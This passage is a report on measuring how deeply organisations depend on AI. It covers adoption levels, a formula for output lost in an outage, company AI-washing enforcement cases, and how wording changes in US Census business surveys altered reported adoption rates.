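# How deeply organisations use AI: measuring operational dependence behind announced adoption

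## What is the difference between using AI and depending on it?

AI adoption is the uptake of artificial intelligence by organisations in their work. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, this has mostly meant large language models, which are programs that read and write text and, in recent versions, operate other software. Economists track adoption because they expect it to affect productivity and employment. Financial regulators track it because a bank that has given some of its work to a model may be unable to do that work when the model fails. Anyone forecasting harms that grow with deployment needs to know how widely AI is deployed.

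Most published figures count the organisations that answer yes to a question about use. The count depends on the wording. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites US figures of 7% for AI in producing goods or services and 17% for AI in any business function. However the question is worded, a yes may come from a firm where one employee occasionally looks something up or from a firm that stops shipping when the model is down. Castellacci also complains that researchers often use "adopting", "using", "implementing" and "innovating with" AI interchangeably, and seldom state which of these their data record.

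### Five levels

1. Announced adoption: the organisation claims in public that it uses AI, whether in a filing, an earnings call, a press release or a layoff notice.
2. Any use: at least one person or system in the organisation used AI during some stated period.
3. Regular use: people come back to it week after week.
4. Embedded use: the organisation has arranged roles, software or staffing around AI in some regular process.
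5. Operational dependence: the organisation would lose output without its AI. This one is a quantity, the share of output that would go missing if the AI went away for a given time.

The line between any use and regular use depends on where the threshold is set. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), a proposal for measuring adoption from usage logs, describes the two thresholds that Microsoft applies to Copilot, its office assistant. An "active" user has performed one intentional action in the past 28 days. A "habitual" user has used the tool in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. Neither threshold reaches level four. Young points out that an employee who tries the assistant twice a week looks the same on a usage dashboard as one whose whole job has changed around it. The first employee would also pass the habitual test if they kept this up for a few months.

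Identifying embedded use requires looking at the process around the tool. EIG (2026), a US think tank, separates formal use, which a firm has explicitly integrated into production, from informal use, where workers use AI ad hoc. The US Census Bureau now asks businesses about some signs of formal use. A supplement to its two-weekly Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) covers training, workflow adjustments and new technology investments (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*).

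Castellacci describes an example from 2025, in which the consulting firm KPMG gave 200,000 pages of its own records of past system migrations to the AI assistant that SAP sells with its business software. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving around ninety minutes a day. KPMG trained no model, and its competitors can buy the same assistant. The case is at level four because of the effort KPMG put into choosing which documents to give the assistant.

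Not every firm moves through the five levels in order. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it, and that firms sometimes adopt it without any worker using it for tasks. EIG adds that AI can be built into specialised software without the user's knowledge. A firm could therefore believe it uses no AI, answer no to the survey, and still lose output if the model behind that software went down.

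Levels of AI use can differ between applications within one organisation. Castellacci argues that a firm may hold many AI applications at once, such as a purchased assistant and an in-house model, and that questions such as how new an application is, or who built it, make sense only for a single application. The same goes for regular and embedded use. A bank may have a chat assistant at level three and a fraud model at level four, so "how deeply does this bank use AI?" has two answers. Dependence is easier to describe for the whole organisation, since output belongs to the organisation as a whole.

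*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses another scale, scoring the annual reports of large US companies from 1 (no evidence of current adoption) to 5 (AI is "deeply embedded across business functions and operations"). A 5 corresponds roughly to what this report calls embedded use, but it is based on the company's own description. The score doesn't measure what the company could still do without the AI.

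### Breadth, intensity and delegation

Between a bare yes and dependence lie three quantities that people often run together under the word "depth".

Breadth is the number of business functions or tasks in which an organisation uses AI. The BTOS supplement counts it across fifteen functions, including finance, human resources, marketing and customer service. Intensity is how much AI the organisation uses per worker, measured in hours, messages or tokens (the units of text, often parts of words, that a model reads or writes). *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) calculates weekly messages and tokens per employee from the records of ChatGPT's corporate version. It also calculates active users per employee, which it calls breadth. In what follows, breadth always means functions or tasks.

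Delegation means handing a whole task to AI. Its opposite is what Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, calls augmentation, in which the person and the model work on the task together. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, a recurring report on its business customers, makes much the same distinction between a chat assistant that helps someone think through a problem and an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to find information, edit files and carry out tasks with many steps.

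Breadth, intensity and delegation can each be high while the other two are low. A charity where every department, from payroll to fundraising, asks a chatbot one question a month has great breadth but very little intensity or delegation. A translator who works through every sentence with an assistant, all day, has high intensity in a single function and delegates nothing. An accounts office that lets an agent compile one short monthly report from start to finish delegates completely, but only a very small amount of work.

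In OpenAI's usage data for eight industries, manufacturing ranked first for intensity of ChatGPT use but at or near the bottom for intensity of API use. The API is the interface that lets companies build models into their own software. A forecaster who had only the ChatGPT figure would rank manufacturers as the heaviest AI users of the eight.

### Dependence over an outage

None of these quantities gives the loss if the AI disappears. For an outage of length t, define

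D(t) = 1 − (output without AI ÷ output with AI),

where both outputs cover the same t days. If D(t) is 0 the organisation loses nothing, and if it is 1 the organisation produces nothing. A negative value is possible as well, and would mean that the AI had been slowing people down. Only one of the two outputs ever happens, so the other is always an estimate.

Suppose the assistant saves the KPMG consultants the reported ninety minutes in an eight-hour day. The same work would take nine and a half hours by hand, so in eight hours without the assistant they would produce 8/9.5, or about 84%, of their usual output. D is therefore about 16% for that job. This assumes the consultants can still do migrations by hand, as they presumably could in 2025.

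The idea comes from disaster economics. Barker and Santos, in *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, model how "inoperability", the share of an industry's planned output that it fails to produce, changes over time. Rose (2018), in *Measuring Economic Resilience to Disasters*, measures resilience as the share of the maximum potential loss that people avoid. According to a New York Fed slide deck, businesses in the World Trade Center area relocated quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which reduced a potential loss of $58.4 billion to $16.1 billion, avoiding 72% of it.

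Rose's measure suggests splitting dependence in two:

D(t) = S × (1 − R(t)).

S is the share of output that passes through a step AI performs. R(t) is the share of that output the organisation keeps producing during an AI outage by using its fallback. The fallback is the people, skills, software or second supplier that could take over.

R can rise or fall as t increases. It rises as workers find the old templates, managers reassign staff, or the firm signs up with another supplier. Rose distinguishes static resilience, making the best use of what is left at a given moment, from dynamic resilience, the speed of recovery, and a firm may have plenty of one and little of the other. R falls when a buffer runs out. Barker and Santos separate lost production from lost deliveries, because a factory with a full warehouse can keep delivering for a while after its machines stop. Where storage is impractical,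 back-up capacity serves the same purpose. An office's equivalent is its stock of finished work. Once that runs out, unanswered queries and unchecked documents pile up until they block tasks that never needed AI.

Firms often make up lost production later. According to the New York Fed slides, such rescheduling avoids about 25% of potential losses in a 90-day closure of Port Arthur, Texas. D(t) is counted only until the AI comes back, so work made up afterwards reduces the final loss but not D(t). In a long outage, firms make up some of the work before the AI returns, which does reduce D(t).

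### Three firms that all answer yes

Take three invented firms. All of them tell a surveyor that they used AI in the past two weeks.

At a law office with 40 staff, two people draft emails with a chatbot. A retailer with 500 staff uses a customer-service bot but keeps employees in reserve who know how to answer customers themselves. A software firm with 60 staff uses agents to write, test and deploy the code for every release of its product.

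| | Law office | Retailer | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth (functions out of 15) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Intensity (tokens per employee per day) | 250 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Delegation (share of AI tasks handed over whole) | 0% | 80% | 90% |
| D(1 day) | about 0% | 4% | 10% |
| D(30 days) | 0.1% | 1% | 64% |

Suppose the chatbot saves each of the law office's two users an hour a week. That is about 0.1% of the office's 1,600 weekly working hours, too little for anyone to notice on any single day.

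Suppose a tenth of the retailer's sales depend on a customer getting an answer, and the bot settles 80% of questions alone. S is then 8%. On the first day without the bot, the reserve staff cover half of the gap, so the retailer loses 4% of its sales. From the second day they cover seven-eighths of it, and the daily loss drops to 1%. D, the average daily loss over thirty days, is 1.1%.

The software firm's output is its releases, and all of them pass through the agents, so S is 100%. For the first three days it can ship work that was already finished, and it loses only the urgent fixes, which are 10% of output. Once that work runs out, its engineers write and test by hand at 30% of the normal pace, so the firm loses 70% of its daily output for the remaining 27 days. The average loss over the 30 days is 64%.

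An observer who judged the two larger firms by a one-day outage would overestimate how much the retailer depends on AI over a month and greatly underestimate how much the software firm does.

The software firm's D(30 days) also depends on what "without AI" means. If only its usual provider fails, and a rival's model restores 95% of output from day eight, the figure drops from 64% to about 14%. Anyone forecasting dependence therefore has to specify whether the firm loses one supplier or all AI.

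### Why heavy use and dependence come apart

At a marketing agency where everyone writes with an assistant for most of the day, S is large, and so is the token bill. But the writers can switch to another company's assistant within the hour, or write unaided somewhat more slowly, so R is close to one and the agency would lose little without its current assistant. A bank might use a small model to check each outgoing payment for sanctioned recipients. The model reads a few lines per payment, and almost nobody on the staff knows it is there. If the bank may not release unscreened payments and has too few people to screen them by hand, nearly all of its payments stop when the model does. D is therefore close to one from the first day, even though use is light.

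Regulators call a case like the bank's "critical". The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) applies the term to an AI service whose failure could significantly impair an institution's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal obligations. The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, adds that a service may be less critical if the institution can easily replace it, and that criticality can change as reliance grows. In a 2024 UK survey that the Board cites, financial firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material. These ratings are the firms' own and predate most current AI agents, but they suggest that a long list of AI uses can contain relatively few that matter much.

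### Which evidence bears on which level

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements | Announced adoption | Whether anyone uses the AI |
| Business surveys | Any use, breadth, some signs of embedded use | How much would stop without it |
| Payment records | Purchases, a rough sign of any use | Free tools and idle subscriptions |
| Telemetry (usage records that providers' systems generate automatically) | Regular use, intensity, delegation | Whether a fallback exists |
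| Job postings and reorganised work | Embedded use | Whether the old method still works |
| Productivity data | Effects of embedded use, indirectly | Which firms, and how much is due to AI |
| Outages and other withdrawals | Operational dependence | Losses in outages longer than those observed |

Neighbouring rows in the table differ more than they appear to. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that one company may pay for a subscription its staff rarely use, while at another a single team runs AI in production and most of the company has changed nothing. Chatterji and colleagues account for the first case in their data by keeping weeks in which a customer's account was active but unused, and counting them as zero use. At the other end of the table, the Financial Stability Board warns that surveys alone may not be enough to judge criticality, because this requires close knowledge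 of how the AI interacts with an institution's operations.

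## How far can company statements about AI be trusted?

Company announcements are the easiest evidence of AI use to collect, but also the easiest to distort. A company chooses which uses to mention and how to describe them, and few outsiders can check its claims.

### Reasons to say too much, and too little

Investors give companies a reason to exaggerate their use of AI. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found that Chinese listed companies with the most inflated AI talk earned unusually high share returns for three to six months after disclosure, and unusually low ones over six to twelve months. They also cite Li (2025), who found a similar short-run gain for US companies around earnings releases. A manager whose pay depends on this year's share price can benefit from the gain before it reverses.

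That reward may be shrinking. Emerging Europe's *Plug and pray* reports that an analyst at the data company FactSet counted a record 331 earnings calls that mentioned AI between September and December 2025, and that the companies that mentioned it had smaller share-price gains than those that didn't. The two groups probably differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that mentioning AI no longer raises share prices.

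Companies also make claims about AI to their customers. Fleischaker (2026) notes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that many of the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) recent cases over exaggerated AI claims concern marketing to other businesses. A buyer who believes such a claim may repeat it in good faith in its own annual report.

Companies also have reasons not to disclose how they use AI. Regulators and shareholders can test the claims in a detailed description of an AI system, and competitors can copy what it describes. Clients may object to a model processing their documents. VentureBeat reports that Steve Hasker of Thomson Reuters, which sells an AI assistant to lawyers, stressed an "ironclad guarantee" that customers' input will not become part of its AI output.

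Company statements about AI can be wrong because management doesn't always know how employees use it. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account against company rules has reason to hide it, as does one who uses AI to finish the day's work by lunch and doesn't want more. Their employer can honestly deny using AI, and a stricter ban might only make employees hide it more carefully. Even approved use can surprise management. At Epic, a health-software company, people outside software development account for over half the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and VentureBeat reports that Epic had not anticipated how support staff took it up.

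### What was false in the false claims

The most blatant false claim is that a company has AI when it has none. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, settled its first two cases of this kind in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that clients' data made its AI better at predicting which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

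The case of Presto Automation is more useful to a forecaster because its AI did exist. Presto sold voice ordering for restaurant drive-throughs, and in five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023 it claimed that the product "eliminat[es] human order taking". The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) reports that the software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who typed in the order. Workers entered every order in the first version of Presto's own technology, and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version that Presto began to pilot in June 2023.

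Presto had also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. This figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by the workers abroad. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that the AI was doing "NONE of the work". Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

A restaurant that bought the first version had come to depend on a remote call centre, because the software could not process an order without the workers there. If the speech recognition had failed, those workers could perhaps have taken orders by ear.

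US prosecutors make a similar allegation against Albert Saniger, who raised more than $40 million for his shopping app, Nate. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he told investors the app could buy goods online "without human intervention", apart from some edge cases. Prosecutors say the actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the internal dashboard showing this rate. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) adds that the company allegedly prioritised investors' orders so that they would go through smoothly. If so, an investor who tried the app before investing would have learned very little. As of June 2026, Saniger had pleaded not guilty, and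 his was the first case over AI disclosure to head for trial instead of a settlement.

Several cases from 2026 involve AI companies or executives accused of inventing demand. In April, prosecutors indicted two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI business automation, on charges of fabricating "virtually all" of its customer relationships and revenue (Carrier Management, 2026). In August, the SEC settled with GenesisAI, a would-be marketplace for AI models. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company had advertised a waitlist of customers that did not exist and revenue projections of up to $250 million that had no reasonable basis. Adoption estimates that add up vendors' customer lists would count such customers as users.

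The FTC settled with Air AI, which it had accused of misleading small businesses about how much they would grow and earn. The judgment was for $18 million, but the operators could not afford that and will pay $50,000, according to CFO Dive.

Nobody can calculate a rate of false claims from these cases. Lawyers don't agree on how many there are. Fleischaker writes that the FTC started more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, while DLA Piper (2026) counts three over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026. The periods differ, and the definitions probably do too. Most of the defendants also sold AI, or a service supposedly built on it. A manufacturer that overstates how much its planners use a chatbot is less likely to face a case, because investors would struggle to show that the exaggeration cost them money.

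Private lawsuits are moving closer to the question of how deeply companies use AI. Fortune (2026) reports 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years, most of which include allegations that companies overstated their AI. Many of the newer disputes are about whether the AI changes the economics of the business, not whether it exists.

### Talk in filings, set against signs of use

Most corporate text about AI doesn't report any use of it, so it cannot be false in the way Presto's was. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, examined about 33,000 filings from companies that belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at some point between 2017 and 2025. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI, which a language model sorted. A passage counted as operational only if it named the company or one of its units, an AI technology and an application, and stated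 that the company was already using the technology. The model alone missed almost half of the operational passages, so Karasan corrected the totals with an audit of 1,000 passages.

Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, passages about AI rose from 29 to 185 per 100 filings, a factor of 6.3. Operational passages rose from 7.6 to 24.9, a factor of 3.3, and their share of all AI passages fell from 26% to 13%. So an analyst who measured AI use by counting mentions would have overstated the growth in reported use almost twofold.

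The growth was in general or unclear remarks about AI, which can include risk warnings that investors have good reason to want. About 6% of the later passages described plans, and the audit found none that described pilots, so plans and pilots don't account for the difference.

Mentions of AI also increased before descriptions of its operational use did. In 2023, passages about AI jumped from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while passages describing operational use stayed just under 9. The operational passages then rose to 25 per 100 filings in 2024 and 39 in 2025. The yearly figures are less reliable than the totals for each period, but they suggest that a surge in AI mentions is weak evidence of use in the same year. The figures also don't count deployments, since a company can describe the same application in several passages.

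Wen and Guo compared companies' talk about AI with their spending and skills, rather than with other talk as Karasan did. They used quarterly data on non-financial companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. They measured talk by multiplying the frequency of AI keywords in financial reports by an exaggeration score that a vision-language model gave each company's investor slides. They measured action by combining the share of patents on core algorithms, the share of AI in intangible assets and the share of pay going to key technical staff. A company's talk did not predict its later action, and the gap between the two was wider among companies that had trouble raising money.

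Part of this result may come from how they built the talk measure. The score rises with exaggeration, so it picks out companies that claim to do more with AI than they actually do, and such companies are unlikely to invest heavily later. Li's US study, which Wen and Guo summarise, is less open to this objection because it measured AI talk itself rather than exaggeration. After allowing for fixed differences between companies, Li found that past talk barely predicted later investment in staff with AI skills.

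Both studies have a more serious limit as evidence about dependence, because patents and specialist staff show only that a company is building AI. A company that buys AI may need neither, like KPMG in the SAP assistant example. An insurer could run half its claims handling on a rented model without employing a machine-learning engineer. The findings are good evidence against reading AI talk as a sign of technical investment, but much weaker evidence that companies that talk a lot about AI don't use it.

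Wen and Guo also report that long-term investors, such as social security funds and large mutual funds, cut their holdings in companies whose statements about AI went further than their actions. These investors had visited the companies, which suggests that the gap can be seen in person. Forecasters can rarely make such visits.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Layoff notices are company statements too, and blaming AI sounds better than admitting to overhiring. US employers cited AI as a factor in more than 50,000 planned job cuts in 2025, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that TechSpot reports. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to the December 2026 Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

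Both figures rely on the employer's own explanation. An employer that cuts 1,000 jobs may have lost a large contract and bought a customer-service bot in the same year, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the cuts each one caused. Challenger's figure also includes planned cuts, some of which may change.

There is decent evidence that employers overstate AI's role in layoffs and hiring freezes. The Daily Upside cites a survey by Resume.org, a résumé-writing service, in which 59% of 1,000 US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining such decisions because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints. Resume.org has an interest in the results because it sells to job-seekers, but respondents had little to gain from admitting this. Sam Altman also says that some firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, even though his company, OpenAI, would benefit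 if people believed AI had caused them. TechSpot reports that executives often present layoffs as a step towards AI while the automation they cite is still experimental.

The research firm Forrester estimates that AI and automation eliminated fewer than 100,000 US jobs in 2025. The Daily Upside presents this as a correction to the headlines, but the estimate is consistent with Challenger's figure of 50,000. The two figures differ mainly in the tone of their coverage.

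Some attributions are probably sound. Forrester's analyst considers software development less prone to this kind of excuse, because AI writes good code and has visibly changed how developers work. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that the company's AskHR agent had taken over the work of a few hundred personnel staff. Emerging Europe notes that IBM's total headcount still rose, because IBM spent the savings on programmers and salespeople. A forecaster who looked only at net employment, in company accounts or in firms' reports to the Census Bureau, would have missed the replacement.

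Layoffs that a company falsely attributes to AI can still make it more dependent on AI, so the departures deserve more attention than the stated reason. Suppose a company dismisses its support team for lack of money and credits a chatbot that in fact answers few questions. With nobody else left, the company then has to make the chatbot answer more of them. The original statement was false, but the company has lost its fallback, and R, the share of affected output that it could keep producing in an outage, has dropped.

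### Surveys paid for by sellers

AI vendors publish surveys that resemble research but serve much the same purpose as announcements. Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in the United States in late 2025 for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. Eighty per cent said their investments in AI agents were already delivering measurable economic returns. Of the respondents, 57% said they used agents for multi-stage workflows and 86% said they used coding agents for production code.

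In February 2026 Anthropic's head of the Americas, Kate Jensen, told business customers that the 2025 hype about enterprise agents had "turned out to be mostly premature". She said many pilots had failed to reach production.

Both statements can be true. A technical leader with one profitable coding agent and four abandoned pilots belongs to the 80%. But the survey percentage doesn't reflect the four pilots, and a reader could easily take it to mean that 80% of agent projects pay off. Jensen's remark also came from a seller. She blamed a "failure of approach" at an event where Anthropic was presenting a new approach.

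The choice of respondents matters at least as much. Engineering leaders and IT executives are most likely to have bought agents and to defend the purchase. Castellacci cites US figures in which 17% of firms used AI in any business function, so a sample in which 57% run multi-stage agents comes from a different population. Respondents also report their own returns. Fleischaker writes that the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, has objected to productivity claims based on users' perceptions instead of measured data. Survey answers about returns have the same weakness unless someone has checked the accounts behind them.

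### What a usable statement contains

Karasan's test for an operational passage is a good start because it requires an organisation, a technology, an application and current use. Presto's claims would have passed it, so a forecaster needs more. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that SEC staff consider whether a company describes AI uses that are planned or under way and whether it has a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. Those questions test honesty, but estimating depth requires four facts: the process, the volume of work, the date, and the share of cases handled without a person.

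Here are four real statements judged by that standard. The Novo Nordisk claim comes from Anthropic's report, and the Spotify claim comes from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February event.

| Statement | Process | Volume | Date | Share without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presto: "non-intervention" above 95% | Drive-through orders | None in the claims the SEC quotes | January 2023 | Misleading: left out workers abroad |
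| IBM: AskHR does the work of a few hundred staff | Personnel queries | Only in staff equivalents | 2025 | Not given |
| Novo Nordisk: clinical study documents in 10 minutes, once 10+ weeks | Clinical study reports | Not given | By early 2026 | Not given; people still review |
| Spotify: over 650 AI-generated code changes a month | Code migration and updates | 650 a month, about half of all updates | February 2026 | Not given |

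Spotify's statement is the best of the four. It includes a numerator and something close to a denominator, and an outsider could ask for the same figure a year later. It doesn't show how much checking each change needs. Novo Nordisk's ten minutes presumably covers only the drafting, because review cycles fell by half, according to the same account, so reviewers are still at work.

The word "person" also needs a definition, as the Presto case showed. The definition should include contractors, the supplier's staff and anyone who checks the result before it takes effect.

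An insurer could meet the whole standard in two sentences: "In October 2026 we closed 40,000 motor claims. In 31,000 of them, no employee, contractor or supplier's worker read the file before we paid." If all claims count equally as output, S, the share of output that passes through the AI, is at least 77.5% for that department. It is higher if the model also did part of the work on the other 9,000. To estimate R, the forecaster would still have to ask how many people at the insurer know how to close a claim by hand.

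## What do national business surveys count, and why do they disagree?

Businesses have less reason to exaggerate their AI use in a confidential government questionnaire than when addressing investors. Surveys also reach firms that never mention AI in public. Yet their results differ widely. According to one survey, 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, while according to another, 78% of the US labour force worked at firms that used it.

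### One question every two weeks

The 18% comes from BTOS. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses every year and divides it into six panels of roughly 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so it reaches each business once every twelve weeks. The sample includes employers of every size but leaves out farms, railways, religious organisations and government bodies.

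The U.S. Census Bureau's *BTOS Core Questionnaire* has 24 questions, most of them about topics such as demand, hiring and prices. The main AI question is whether the business used AI in the last two weeks, and another is whether it expects to do so within six months. Respondents can answer yes, no or "do not know". The bureau divides the number of yes answers by the number of all answers, so a "do not know" lowers the published rate as much as a no.

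Participation is voluntary, and most businesses don't respond. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025, or one in ten of the businesses asked. The bureau corrects for differences in response by state, sector and size, but its top size class starts at 20 employees, so it treats a firm with 25 staff and one with 10,000 as the same size. If firms that are keen on AI respond more readily than similar firms that aren't, the correction won't remove the resulting bias.

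### From 3.7% to 25%

The series has three parts because the bureau has changed the question twice. Most of the figures in this table since November 2025 come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Census data by the consultant Kent Applied.

| Period | What the bureau asked about | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
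| February 2024 | Same | 5.4% |
| Early 2025 | Same | about 7% |
| September 2025 | Same | about 10% |
| Two weeks to 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to 12 July 2026 | Same | 21.5% |
| Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | Same | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
| Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Same | 25.0% |

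The table is most reliable for growth measured with the same question wording. The wording did not change between November 2025 and early October 2026, and the rate rose by 7.3 points, or about 42%. The bureau replaced its whole sample in late July, but the rate did not visibly jump. It was 21.5% in the last round from the old sample and 21.8% in the first round from the new one.

Changes from one round to the next mean much less, because consecutive rounds go to different firms. In early February 2026 the rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5%, probably because that round's panel contained fewer AI users than the others. The rate was 17.3% when the bureau surveyed the same panel in November, and there was another small dip when it surveyed that panel again in early May. Comparing each round with the one twelve weeks earlier avoids this problem, as long as both come from the same yearly sample.

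Large firms are more likely to report using AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six survey rounds up to 4 October 2026 and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% for those with 50 to 99. Below 50 employees, the rate varies only between 21% and 24%, and firms with one to four employees (23.3%) are slightly ahead of those with five to nine (21.1%). The smallest firms caught up recently. Grundy and Breaux found that reported use grew only among firms with 20 or more staff between December 2025 and May 2026, with no significant change among smaller ones.

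The figures for large firms are also the noisiest. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo circulated a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", based on a fall from around 14% to 12% over the summer. Allen's figures imply that a typical survey round includes only about 440 firms of that size. A rate of 12% from 440 firms has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points, and averaging several rounds reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Under the broader question, the large-firm rate rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

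Answers to the question about future use have predicted actual use fairly well so far. Allen reports that in early 2025 around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use matched those plans by the end of June. At the end of 2025, a little over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the usage rate in late June was 21.7%.

### What changed when "production" became "any business function"

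Until the autumn of 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". From 17 November, it asked about use "in any of its business functions". *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick et al., St. Louis Fed, 2026) describes the change as a natural experiment, meaning one that lets analysts compare answers before and after without designing a trial. The reported rate of AI use rose from about 10% to 17%.

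Some of that rise could have been real growth, since a federal shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change. But the rate grew by only about 0.16 points a week over the following eleven months. At that pace, six weeks would have added about one point, which leaves about six points attributable to the wording. The bureau also launched a supplement of AI questions on the day of the change, which may have made respondents think harder about the main question. Any such effect was probably small, because the rate kept rising after the supplement ended in February.

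Many firms had evidently answered no while using AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's explanation for changing its question. Some respondents did not think their business produced goods or services. Others answered no but, when interviewers pressed them, described AI in hiring, accounting or their ordinary office software. Ramp, a payments company with its own adoption index, had criticised the old question for most of a year.

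The jump differed by industry. Allen's figures imply that reported AI use rose from under 5% to about 12% among manufacturers, an increase of 159%, and from about 23% to 33% in professional services, an increase of 47%. A factory manager who read "producing goods" presumably thought of the production line and overlooked AI used in the sales office. At a consulting firm, writing a report with a chatbot is producing a service, so the old question already covered it.

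People disagree about whether the new question is better. Grundy and Breaux say the original wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. On that view, the higher rate includes a lot of trivial use. Ramp replies that back offices do a large share of US work and that AI is already changing tasks there. Both are probably right about some of the additional firms that answer yes to the new question, but neither wording separates trivial uses from important ones.

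The change in wording also broke the bureau's time series. A Census economist who spoke to Ramp opposed the change because researchers would lose the trend from 2023 to 2025. The bureau switched everyone at once. If it had sent the old wording to half of a panel and the new wording to the other half, analysts could have linked the two series. Without that link, a chart that joins them into one line shows a surge in late 2025 that mostly didn't happen.

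### What changed when AI became "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers official federal documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). These include the Census Bureau's questionnaires, and since 19 October the bureau has asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)".

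This is a cleaner experiment in that the order had nothing to do with how businesses use AI and the bureau missed no rounds. But the examples in the question have also changed since November 2025, from technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition to uses such as marketing, pricing and customer service. If the bureau changed the examples in the same round as the name, the results mix the effects of both changes.

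The share of yes answers barely changed after the renaming, falling from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first round and rising to 25.0% in the second. The panels in those two rounds had last answered twelve weeks earlier, when the question still used the term AI, and their rates had since risen by 2.4 and 2.6 points. In the six rounds before the renaming, the average rise over twelve weeks was 2.5 points, although those comparisons span the July change of sample. So there is no sign that the new name reduced the share of yes answers.

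The share of businesses answering "do not know" may have risen since the renaming. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts it at 13.9% since then, compared with 10–11% in late 2025, according to Allen. In health care and social assistance, 27.6% said yes and 63.0% said no in the last round before the renaming, which leaves about 9% unsure.

IBTimes UK notes that nobody has established a link to the new name, and two or three rounds are limited evidence. But if the name did confuse people, it probably confused mostly firms that would otherwise have answered no, because the yes answers stayed on trend. A bakery owner who knows she has no AI might still hesitate when asked about something called Super Intelligence. It's also possible that some firms moved from yes to unsure while others moved from no to yes, and we can't rule this out from the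 published totals.

How analysts treat unsure respondents now matters more. With 25.0% answering yes and 13.9% unsure, the true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 39%, even if every yes and no is correct. Excluding unsure respondents gives a rate of 29%, compared with 27.5% in early October, assuming that 10.5% were unsure then. An analyst who excludes them would report growth of 1.5 points in a month, when the share answering yes grew by 0.4 points.

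A better test will begin on 11 January 2027, when the panel that first saw the new term in October starts to see it again. If fewer of those firms are unsure the second time, unfamiliarity with the term is probably why more were unsure the first time.

### How the same answers give two rates

Allen compares three surveys from late 2025. BTOS found that 18% of firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, found that 41% of workers used generative AI for work. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Atlanta Fed questions senior executives, found that firms using AI employed 78% of the labour force. The last figure is employment-weighted, so each firm counts in proportion to its number of employees.

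Weighting can change a survey's result substantially. In a hypothetical economy, 1,000 small firms employ half of the workers and ten large firms employ the other half.

| | Small firms | Large firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
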